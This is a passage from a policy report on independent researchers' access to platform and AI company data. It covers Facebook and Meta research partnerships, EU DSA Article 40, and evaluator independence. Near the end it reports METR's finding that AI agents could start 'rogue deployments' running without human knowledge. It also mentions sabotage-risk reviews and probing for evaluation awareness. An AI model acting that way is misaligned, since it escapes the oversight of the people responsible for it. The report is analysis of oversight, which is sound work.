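| Other news | 24% | 50% | 39% |
| Not news | 74% | 23% | 55% |

The threshold alone nearly tripled the apparent share of fake news. Unlike with noise, researchers can't correct this bias using only the dataset, because it has no record of the missing links. Allen and colleagues could measure the bias only because they had data from outside Facebook.

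Facebook's own dataset put the share of fake news even higher, at 10%. Part of the reason emerged in September 2021, when Facebook admitted that it had left out the roughly half of its US users whose political leanings it couldn't detect. Alba (2021) reports in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that researchers had relied on the data for about two years. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic, found the error (The Independent) by comparing the dataset with a report on popular content that Facebook had just published.

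Facebook's staff gave Allen and colleagues early access to corrected data for an addendum to their paper (2022). With the correction, the share of fake news fell from 10% to 7%, exactly as expected given the threshold. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, so it was probably an honest mistake. But Social Science One's senior academics, who were supposed to vouch for the data, hadn't noticed that it left out half the country.

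### The 2020 election studies

For the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook tried a different arrangement, in which outside academics would design studies of Facebook and Instagram and the company's researchers would run them on the original data. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics, who already had links to Social Science One.

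After initial meetings with the company, which later renamed itself Meta, the team chose four topics: polarisation, political participation, knowledge and misperceptions, and trust in democratic institutions (Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*). The academics could design experiments using features that Meta could already switch on or off. Some wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarisation, but Meta refused.

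Several rules protected the results:

- The academics took no money from Meta, although Meta paid for the studies.
- The team *preregistered* the studies, recording its hypotheses and analyses before it had results. It therefore couldn't quietly drop a question whose answer Meta disliked.
- An outside academic led each paper, and the academics had the final say over its conclusions.
- Meta could block work on legal or privacy grounds.
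- Meta's executives couldn't see findings until a few weeks before publication.
- Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project and reported on it independently.

The academics could check code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran an analysis, but they never held the raw data on individual users and couldn't explore it on their own computers as they normally would.

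The experiments were far larger than academics could have run alone. Each of the first three lasted three months.

| What changed for some users | Approximate number of participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Feed showed the newest posts first, with no ranking algorithm | 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | Less time on the platforms; more political and untrustworthy content; no significant change in polarisation |
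| Feed had no reshared posts | 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news and less knowledge of the news; no significant change in polarisation |
| Feed had about a third less content from like-minded sources | 23,000 on Facebook | More content from the other side; no measurable change in eight political attitudes |
| Users left the platform for six weeks | 20,000 on Facebook, 16,000 on Instagram | Less political participation, mostly online; almost no change in polarisation |

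A further paper analysed the political news seen by 208 million American users. It found that part of Facebook's news audience was almost entirely conservative, with no liberal equivalent, and that most stories that fact-checkers had rated false circulated there. Meta's involvement therefore didn't stop the team from publishing unwelcome results.

The experiments show that changing one person's feed for a few months had little effect on that person's politics. They can't show how Facebook had already affected American politics over more than a decade, or what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once and publishers and politicians adapted. Stroud and Tucker said they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed, and suggested the experiments might have been too short (UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023)).

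### Independence by permission

Wagner followed the project through more than 500 hours of meetings. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he called the work rigorous and trustworthy. But he didn't think the project should be a model for other collaborations, because it was "independence by permission" from Meta.

In one of Wagner's examples, Meta refused to give academics working on a paper data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the paper, one of the academics mentioned that it would have been nice to have such data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have provided it. Another team on the project was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or something worse. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question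 truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything, so outsiders would need to know what data existed before they could ask for it.

Meta also influenced the order of the work. Its researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing them first. There were good reasons to agree, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. But this meant the first headlines were mostly about how little Facebook mattered, while governments were considering new rules for platforms. The team had planned 17 papers, and Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* lists six as published, the latest from December 2024.

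The publication rules did not cover Meta's own statements about the papers. In its 2023 statement, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Meta stressed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the experiments added to evidence that Meta's platforms alone don't cause harmful polarisation. The journal *Science* and some of the academics objected to his interpretation. Wagner agreed with them and pointed out that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. Stroud and Tucker had at least persuaded Meta not to release the statement before the papers.

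A more serious problem came to light in 2024 with the experiment that compared Facebook's normal feed with a chronological one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its feed algorithm around the election, intended to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The normal feed was the control condition, so its algorithm should have stayed the same. The original paper didn't mention the changes.

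The study had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy content fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain much of the reported difference.

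A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency changes could have affected the result. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is indexed to 100, the normal feed's share is 59.1. If the emergency changes had cut the normal feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 (59.1 / 0.76) without them. The algorithm would then still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by 22% instead of 40.9%. This is only an illustration, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and their periods didn't match exactly. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate.

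The original paper acknowledged that the results might differ with another ranking system, which is a partial defence. But a reader would take that as a warning about other algorithms, not as a sign that this one had changed partway through. The criticism does not imply that Meta made the changes to influence the study. Reducing misinformation after a disputed election was a good reason in itself, and Grabowicz, the senior author of the critique, applauded Meta for doing it (Courthouse News).

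The weakness in the design was that the academics had publicly committed to a plan, but nothing required Meta to register changes to the system they were studying. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to improve its image.

### Access that companies took back

Many researchers could collect public posts through a company's API without a partnership. From 2021, Twitter let approved academics search its full archive and download up to 10 million posts a month for free. It withdrew free research access in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company (Boutopoulou, 2026, in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The company, now called X, introduced new terms in 2026. NetLab UFRJ's *The Data Transparency Crisis* estimates costs of $72,500 under those terms and says that a cap of 2 million posts a month would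 make the lab's work unfeasible regardless of the cost.

Researchers at New York University tried to avoid depending on data supplied by a platform. For their Ad Observatory, volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw on Facebook and the information about why Facebook had shown them. Facebook couldn't remove the extension from volunteers' browsers, but in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its official research tools. It said that they were collecting data without authorisation and cited its privacy agreement with the FTC. An FTC official replied that the agreement didn't prevent exceptions for research in the public interest.

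CrowdTangle declined more slowly. In 2016, Facebook bought the tool, which tracked popular public posts, and let journalists and researchers use it for free. In April 2021, it broke up the CrowdTangle team (Roose, 2021, *Inside Facebook's Data Wars*). Gizmodo Australia reported that Brian Boland, a former Facebook vice president whose job had included CrowdTangle, said executives had turned against the tool because it led to unfavourable coverage. Journalists had used it to show that right-leaning pages often got the most engagement.

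Meta closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Ortutay (2024) reports in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* that dozens of organisations had asked Meta to keep it open until January. Meta replied that CrowdTangle had never given a complete picture and that its new tools were better. Meta's *New Tools to Support Independent Research* (2023) describes the five months' notice as enough time for people to finish current projects. That may have been true for a short study, but a study designed to follow the election could not have been finished before CrowdTangle closed.

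### The Meta Content Library

CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers more material and is in some ways better protected from Meta's influence. A French data centre called CASD reviews all applications, and researchers can publish without showing Meta their manuscripts, according to Meta. But applicants must belong to an academic or nonprofit organisation that does research, which rules out most journalists.

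Researchers must also do most serious analysis in a *clean room*, an online workspace from which they can export very little. Bruns (2026), in *Coming to Terms with the Meta Content Library and Its Limitations*, describes two versions. The one at the University of Michigan now carries a fee, and logging in required connecting to one remote computer through another. Meta's own version is free and much easier to use, but it deletes everything in a researcher's workspace on the first day of each month. Neither suits researchers who want to read and label posts by hand or compare Facebook with other platforms. Bruns calls this a kind of "hostile architecture", but says the library's staff respond to complaints as far as they can.

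In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much researchers could see through the library. They set up an artificial Instagram account that simulated an interest in US politics and recorded every post Instagram recommended to it before the 2024 election. Then they looked for those posts in the library. About half were missing, mostly because the library gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and Instagram had recommended posts from many smaller accounts.

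Meta has since lowered the threshold twice. The current minimum of 100 followers would have excluded only 2.5% of the posts. However, researchers can still download Instagram posts only from accounts that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers. The library also omits much of the information that comes with each post. For one Instagram post, the user's browser received 236 fields, while the library's API provided 100. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record fact-checks or reduced distribution, information that researchers would need to study Meta's moderation.

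In a similar test, TikTok's research tool returned about 75% of recommended posts. The figures come from one account on each platform, so they may not apply to other users. Even so, the method is valuable because it doesn't rely on a company's description of its own data.

### Lessons for access to model internals

The end of free access at Twitter and the closure of CrowdTangle show that a company can withdraw access without breaking any promise. Interpretability researchers would be at least as vulnerable to such a withdrawal, since a probe fitted to one checkpoint may not work on the next. A company that wanted outsiders to begin long projects could guarantee access to a particular checkpoint for the length of each project, including time to answer reviewers, because a fixed notice period protects only work that is nearly finished.

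Facebook's omission of half its users from the data it gave researchers shows the risk of relying on data that outsiders can't verify. Giglietto found the error because he had a second source to compare the data with. Outsiders who receive probe scores from an AI company usually have no second source, so they would struggle to notice if the company had run the wrong checkpoint. A secure enclave could provide a signed record of which weights it ran. Researchers would still need proof that customers use the same weights, which the company could provide by publishing a digital fingerprint of each released model. If the company added noise to activations to protect its weights, it would have to tell researchers how much, or they couldn't correct for the resulting bias.

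Dependence on company staff is harder to remove, because someone has to explain an unfamiliar system. The episode over network data suggests that, as a precaution, companies could give outsiders a full list of the available data, checkpoints and tools, including those they can't use. Outsiders could then ask for something specific, and a company that didn't want to share it would have to refuse openly. OpenAI's embedded evaluators can talk to its engineers, but that helps only if the evaluators know what to ask.

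Meta's refusal to test new features shows how a company can limit what researchers study without interfering with their findings. An AI company could do the same by offering only a fixed list of approved probes. An interface like NNsight would let researchers run experiments that the company hasn't thought of.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Platform data are records of people's private lives. Privacy law delayed Social Science One's dataset, and privacy was the reason for both the noise and the sharing threshold. A researcher who runs invented prompts through a language model learns nothing about the company's customers, so an AI company can't reasonably cite privacy as a reason to refuse access. The exceptions are studies that use real conversations, such as training a sparse autoencoder on customers' messages, and attempts to extract personal information that the model memorised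 in training.

AI companies have a stronger case than social-media companies for restricting access to prevent theft. A leak of Facebook's link data could have harmed its users but wouldn't have given anyone a working copy of Facebook, whereas stolen weights would give a thief the whole model. Some restrictions that look obstructive in the Meta Content Library, such as tight limits on downloads, would be easier to justify for activations.

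Most platform researchers study records of past activity, which a company can prepare once as a dataset and give to hundreds of them. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, have to run the model and often change its activations, which takes computing power and engineers' time throughout the research. An AI company could technically keep a promise of access while providing too little of either for anyone to finish an experiment.

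The 2020 election experiments are a closer parallel because they changed a working system, but they needed the consent of thousands of people and can't be repeated now that the election is over. Researchers can alter a separate copy of a model thousands of times without affecting any user, and another team can repeat the experiment if the company keeps the checkpoint. Freezing a copy of a model for three months is also much easier than freezing Facebook's algorithm during a disputed election, so an AI company would have little excuse for changing the system partway through a study.

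AI researchers are worse off than social-media researchers mainly in their ability to verify the data a company gives them. Bekavac and Mayer could test Meta's library against what an ordinary user sees, and the Ad Observatory's volunteers could copy advertisements from their own screens. No customer ever sees a closed model's activations, so outsiders have nothing to compare with the company's numbers.

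## Europe's legal right to platform data in practice

When Meta closed CrowdTangle, researchers could do little but ask the company to reconsider. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, now gives them a right to some platform data, and regulators can enforce that right. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes it as the first legal right of its kind for independent researchers.

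Article 40 applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. By September 2026, the European Commission had designated 28 of them, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Their operators must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children. Researchers can use Article 40 only to study those risks or to judge whether an operator's measures against them work.

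### Public and non-public data

Article 40 contains two rights. Under Article 40(12), researchers can get data that is already visible in a service's interface, such as public posts. They apply directly to the company, which makes the first decision. Both academics and people at nonprofit organisations can apply.

Article 40(4) covers data the public can't see, such as moderation records and logs of what users were shown. Each EU country has a *Digital Services Coordinator*, a regulator that helps to enforce the DSA. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base vets the researcher and, if satisfied, requires the company to provide the data. A successful applicant becomes a *vetted researcher* only for the project in the application, and someone who wants to compare three platforms has to apply three times.

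The second right was supposed to start on February 17, 2024. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit that studies automated systems, applied that day for data on chatbots before the European elections. But the European Commission first had to set out the procedure in a *delegated act*, a set of detailed rules that fills in a law. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access* (2025), these rules took effect on October 29, 2025, which was more than a year after the elections.

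### One application, step by step

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe an early application for data in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool didn't reliably return, and for non-public data, including content that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

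An application of this kind goes through up to seven steps:

1. The researchers show that they meet seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. The data must be necessary and proportionate for the project, which must concern systemic risk in the EU. They must also commit to publishing the results free of charge.
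2. They apply through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or directly to the one where the company is established. A home coordinator makes an initial assessment and passes the application on.
3. The coordinator of establishment has 80 working days to decide.
4. If it approves, it sends the company a *reasoned request*, which specifies the data and a deadline.
5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on either of two grounds. It can argue that it doesn't have access to the data, or that sharing them would seriously weaken security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
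6. If they still disagree, the dispute can go to mediation. In Ireland, a company that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing at all may also need to challenge the request under the Irish Broadcasting Act, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.
7. The researchers get the data on terms the coordinator sets. For sensitive data, these can include working in a *secure processing environment*, much like the clean rooms Meta uses. The coordinator can withdraw access later if the researchers stop meeting the conditions.

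The TikTok application stopped at the third step. The team submitted it to the Dutch coordinator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. Ireland's coordinator refused it on February 19, 2026, about 80 working days later. Irish law governed the whole case because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. The team had expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion.

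The application failed five of the seven conditions. The researchers worked full time at universities but hadn't proved it, because their documents weren't in a language the Irish regulator accepts. The other four failures were more substantial. The researchers hadn't said enough about their independence from commercial interests, their security measures, why they needed these data for these periods, or what they could publish without exposing personal information.

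Goanta and Iamnitchi had prepared their application to the same standard as their successful grant proposals, and two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. They concluded that Article 40(4) is a legal procedure that requires a university to involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A well-staffed university can do that, but a small nonprofit may not be able to.

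Goanta and Iamnitchi also point to a tension between two of the conditions. Researchers must publish their results but protect the data behind them, so other scientists may be unable to check the work. Goanta and Iamnitchi think ordinary academic publication may not be suitable at all for the most sensitive data.

### The first year's results

By May 19, 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications under Article 40(4), according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social-media data, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. No researcher had yet obtained any data, a Commission official said in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

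That was still true four months later, on September 16, when Bruns (2026) reported on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Weller said that coordinators had approved no Article 40(4) applications, and no approval appears to have become public since.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote earlier that month, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request, which the German coordinator still had to assess. AlgorithmWatch wanted to know how many people visit websites after a search and how many stop after reading the AI summary.

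Eighty working days from May 19 ended around September 10, so under the 80-day limit coordinators should have decided all 49 applications by the time of Weller's talk. The most likely explanation for the lack of approvals is that the 80 days don't run continuously. Irish law lets the regulator ask an applicant for more information before it decides, and Bruns reports that coordinators go through several rounds with researchers before they consider approval. Researchers therefore can't rely on the limit when they plan a project.

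Most of this work falls on Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because so many technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. At the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), it was the coordinator of establishment for 15 of the 25 designated services. It asks researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply through their home coordinators, which share the early checks, but Coimisiún na Meán makes the final decision. Having one main decision-maker could make decisions more consistent, but it also creates the kind of bottleneck that Harrington and Vermeulen warned about when they argued against routing all AI research through a single organisation.

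Researchers have had more success with public data, though their success depends heavily on the company. The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory's *DSA40 Data Access Tracker* collects researchers' reports on whether companies granted, refused or had not yet answered their requests. Such tracking shows that X refused about three quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three quarters, according to Bruns's research blog, Snurblog. Researchers choose whether to report to the tracker, so its sample may not be typical. Approval also doesn't guarantee complete data, as Bekavac and Mayer found when they tested TikTok's research tool.

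### Enforcement against companies

The Commission enforces both rights against the largest services, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. So far its cases on researcher access have concerned public data:

| Company | The Commission's concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X | Its terms barred researchers from collecting public data themselves, and its application process put up unnecessary barriers | Fine of €120 million in December 2025 for this and two other breaches; X went to the EU's General Court |
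| Meta | Burdensome procedures left researchers with partial or unreliable data | Preliminary findings in October 2025 |
| TikTok | The same | Preliminary findings in October 2025 |
| AliExpress | Access to public data, among other issues | Binding commitments in place of a fine |

A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides. In its May 2026 summary of its work on public data, the Commission reported a non-compliance decision against only one company, X. The Commission issued that decision about two years after opening its investigation, and the fine doesn't recover the data researchers missed in the meantime.

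Going to court can be faster. In Germany, researchers asked a Berlin court to make X provide public data before the federal election of February 2025. The legal nonprofit Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argued in their application that only urgent proceedings could give them effective protection, since the DSA requires companies to grant access without undue delay. The court ordered X to provide the data, but X contested the order, and the election took place before the dispute was resolved.

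A second case concerned Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026. The court's judgment, *Urteil v. 17.02.2026* (2026), records that in November 2025 researchers asked X for access to its data from January to June, including posts in real time. X didn't grant it, but the Berlin appeal court ruled in the researchers' favour about eight weeks before the vote. That left them time to study the end of the campaign, though not the months they had planned to cover.

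These rulings may not help researchers elsewhere, because the EU's own courts haven't yet settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA against very large services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The rulings also don't help with non-public data. If the Irish regulator refuses a researcher's application, the dispute is with the regulator, and the researcher must pursue it under Irish law.

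### The dispute over what counts as data

Even an approved researcher may disagree with the company about what it has to hand over. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". The delegated act's introduction lists a broad range of examples, including profile data, users' engagement histories, results of *A/B tests* (experiments that show different users different versions of a feature), records of changes to moderation, and internal documents. The list isn't exhaustive, so researchers can ask for other data.

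Companies have argued for sharing less data. Annabell analysed ten responses to the Commission's consultation on the delegated act. The responses covered 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to sharing raw data. Meta argued that companies shouldn't have to create new data, for example by building software to record something they don't already log.

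Companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, so that researchers know what to ask for. Meta's and Google's catalogues mostly link to existing datasets and tools. The retailer Zalando has the broadest catalogue, which includes A/B tests and moderation documents. Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers still have to guess what a company records, as the academics in Meta's election studies sometimes did.

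Meta's objection is partly reasonable, because a right to make companies record anything a researcher requests would have no clear limit. But if companies only had to share data they already keep, a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could stop keeping records of a problem. A fairer rule might require companies to create new data when the cost is small and the risk is serious, with the coordinator judging both.

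Data protection law adds another uncertainty. Researchers who request personal data have to show the coordinator that they comply with the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, usually with an assessment of the risks to the people concerned. In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines have sections on moderation, advertising, recommender systems, children and risk assessment, but none on researchers' access under Article 40. Detailed guidance would have been useful, since privacy also held up Social Science One's dataset for so long.

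### Slow progress, or a gate in a new place

People who think the law is working can point out that new legal rights usually start slowly. The first applicants had to apply before the regulators had published guidance, and later applicants can learn from their mistakes. A refusal now comes from a public body and gives reasons, which researchers using Twitter's data did not get when the company ended free access. Goanta and Iamnitchi still call Article 40 a great tool, and they think the burden of proof reflects how sensitive the data are. The Commission official quoted in May also said the process was improving.

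Critics can reply that regulators have simply replaced companies as gatekeepers. Companies once decided who got non-public data, and they gave it to a few academics, including those who ran Meta's 2020 experiments. Under Article 40(4), regulators decide, and nearly a year after the procedure opened they had approved nobody. Companies also still have influence, because after an approval they can ask for changes, go to mediation or appeal. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, a commentary based on an 18-month pilot of the procedure, blames misaligned incentives, the imbalance between platforms and academia, and operational bottlenecks. Its recommendations include simpler procedures and public funding for research infrastructure.

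The evidence on public data favours the optimists. Regulators and courts have acted against companies that refused access, and Meta has twice lowered the follower threshold in its Content Library, though possibly for reasons unrelated to the law. The critics have so far been right about non-public data. The delay can't be blamed on the companies alone, since no application is known to have reached the stage where a company must respond, so nobody knows how often companies will cite trade secrets or how often coordinators will accept that argument.

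More staff for the Irish regulator and a standard application that universities could adapt would help. But the procedure was built for companies' stored records about their users, which are quite different from an AI model.

### What researchers can request from OpenAI

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to OpenAI, 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function in an average month. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules, including Article 40.

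How much of ChatGPT the designation covers is disputed. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, gives the example of a local election. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for, although that conversation could do more to mislead a voter. Ten months earlier, an expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* had warned that only some of ChatGPT's features could strictly count as search.

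Vermeulen and Lemoine think the law may reach further. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be one of these. Even if it isn't, they say, a model's training and design affect the quality of the information its search function gives people, so researchers have grounds to look more broadly. This seems right in practice, since the same model that chats with users may also choose, summarise and cite web pages.

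The right to public data may be less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying a social network, because ChatGPT's answers are shown only to the person who asked, while posts on a social network are public. Researchers could argue that Article 40(12) allows them to send large numbers of search queries automatically and collect the answers. That would help them study bias in the sources ChatGPT cites, but it would still be black-box access.

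Vetted researchers could ask for much more, such as records of which sources ChatGPT considered and which it cited, how often users clicked through to them, or how OpenAI tested its safeguards against election misinformation. Such requests would resemble AlgorithmWatch's request to Google and fit the delegated act's examples well. Researchers who know what they want can start preparing now, but a decision could take months. If a team applied in the first week of January 2027, the Irish regulator would have until about the start of May to decide. A request for changes could add another month, and mediation could add more time.

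### Whether activations count as data

No court or regulator is known to have decided whether Article 40(4) covers a model's internals. Several kinds of information could be relevant to a systemic risk, and the case for each is different:

| What a researcher might request | Closest example in the delegated act | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of searches, answers and cited sources | Engagement histories | Users' privacy |
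| Comparisons of how two model versions answer | A/B test results | Trade secrets |
| Results of internal safety tests | Internal documents | Trade secrets |
| Activations for a set of prompts | None | OpenAI would have to create the data |
| Weights | None | Theft of the model |

Model behaviour logs have a good chance of qualifying for access, because OpenAI would already hold them and they record what the service did. Privacy would be the main difficulty, which a coordinator could reduce by asking for records with identifying details removed or by having researchers work in a secure environment.

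The argument that Article 40(4) covers activations starts from the open definition of data. DFN's *Datenzugangsrechte nach dem DSA* (2025), a set of slides from Germany's research network, describes the article as covering all platform data that the research requires, including background data on algorithms and recommender systems. Under this interpretation, activations could qualify as background data on an algorithmic system.

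Suppose a team suspects that ChatGPT adjusts its answers about elections to the user's politics, an example Casper and colleagues used to argue for white-box audits. The team could write 10,000 invented prompts of about 100 tokens each, ask OpenAI to run them, and train a probe on the activations to detect whether the model represents the user's political leaning. At 10,000 two-byte activations per token, one layer would produce 20 gigabytes of data. The prompts would contain no personal data, and OpenAI could keep the activations in a secure environment and release only the probe's scores.

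OpenAI would have at least three good replies. Unless it had saved the activations, it could repeat Meta's argument that it needn't create new data, or say that it has no such data to share. It could also claim that the activations reveal trade secrets, which is one of the two grounds for requesting changes. And it could argue that the team doesn't need activations to find out whether the answers are biased, because it could compare the answers given to users with different politics. The auditing games support this last argument, since white-box tools often added little in them.

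A team would therefore have a stronger case if it first studied ChatGPT's answers and found something the answers alone couldn't explain. It might find, for instance, that the bias disappears whenever a prompt looks like a test. The team would then have a specific reason to look for evaluation awareness in the activations, and a coordinator would more readily accept that outputs weren't enough.

Even a favourable decision would cover only some interpretability research. Article 40 gives researchers access to data, which is hard to read as permission to change how a model runs. A team with activations could train probes and perhaps sparse autoencoders, but it couldn't use steering or activation patching to test whether what the probes found affects the model's answers unless OpenAI agreed to run those experiments. A legal right designed for AI models would have to explicitly cover experiments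 as well as data.

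## How outside researchers lose independence and what protects it

A legal right to run experiments would stop a company from turning researchers away, but the company could still influence what they study and what they publish. Because of this influence, an evaluator may find something alarming and never publish it, or nobody may look for it. The second problem is harder to detect because there is no draft that could leak or redaction that researchers could dispute.

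### Who gets in and what they study

A company can influence the results even when its evaluators are strong. Mowshowitz considers all four of OpenAI's partners credible, but outsiders often get access through people they already know. According to METR, its staff tested Anthropic's defences from the inside in early 2026 because an Anthropic employee had initiated the project. In August 2025, Anthropic had asked METR to review a report on *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discloses that some METR staff had already commented informally on drafts. An equally capable group with no contacts at Anthropic would probably not have had either opportunity.

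Companies also influence which questions outside researchers examine. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says that outside assessments can confirm a company's evaluations or claims, add independent methods and supplement its expertise. All three roles start from work the company has already chosen to do. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports do too, because Anthropic writes the argument and METR comments on it.

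A good reviewer can still look beyond the question a company asks. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating dangerous research because it couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that a model could greatly speed up AI research without automating all of it. But METR didn't look deeply into whether a model's ability to automate AI research is a reliable early warning for other fields, since it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. When a company invites only one reviewer, questions outside that reviewer's field may go unexamined.

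### Money, computing power and the next invitation

Outside evaluation is expensive, and charitable funding for it is unpredictable and too small, according to Tech Policy Press. Even an evaluator that refuses a fee may depend on the company for computing power, as Transluce does with OpenAI. Such an evaluator can run its planned tests, but it may have to ask the company for more computing power if it needs a much larger experiment to follow up a surprising result.

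Hope of future access may matter more than money. METR has described this pressure unusually openly in its account of how it made its *Frontier Risk Report* on four AI companies:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have details removed or made anonymous.
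4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

A company could leave the project silently until it approved its disclosures, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some details that supported its main claims were removed without readers being told.

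METR says it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a regulator or customer might have found those comparisons the most useful part of the report.

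METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful author might have cut them anyway, but readers can't check whether METR was equally strict with flattering claims. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

Despite these pressures, METR published the unwelcome conclusion that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. But this was a finding about the industry, which is easier for each company to accept than a finding about itself.

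### A critical review of a named company

METR also criticised Anthropic directly in a review it sent to the company on April 27, 2026. METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the most important question, whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest probability respondents could choose was "<50%". Anthropic also wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered.

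Anthropic had the right to veto this review but didn't use it, and it made no redactions. METR was allowed throughout to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. In the spring exercise, companies couldn't block the public report but could leave without anyone knowing, which may do more harm than a veto whose use people would notice.

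This is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company it works with closely, but the test could have been harder. METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. So Anthropic only had to tolerate criticism of its evidence, not of its decision to release the model. The review also came after Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months, and it didn't cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. We don't yet know whether a company would allow the publication of a review that called an unreleased model too dangerous.

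### Staff who move and staff who talk

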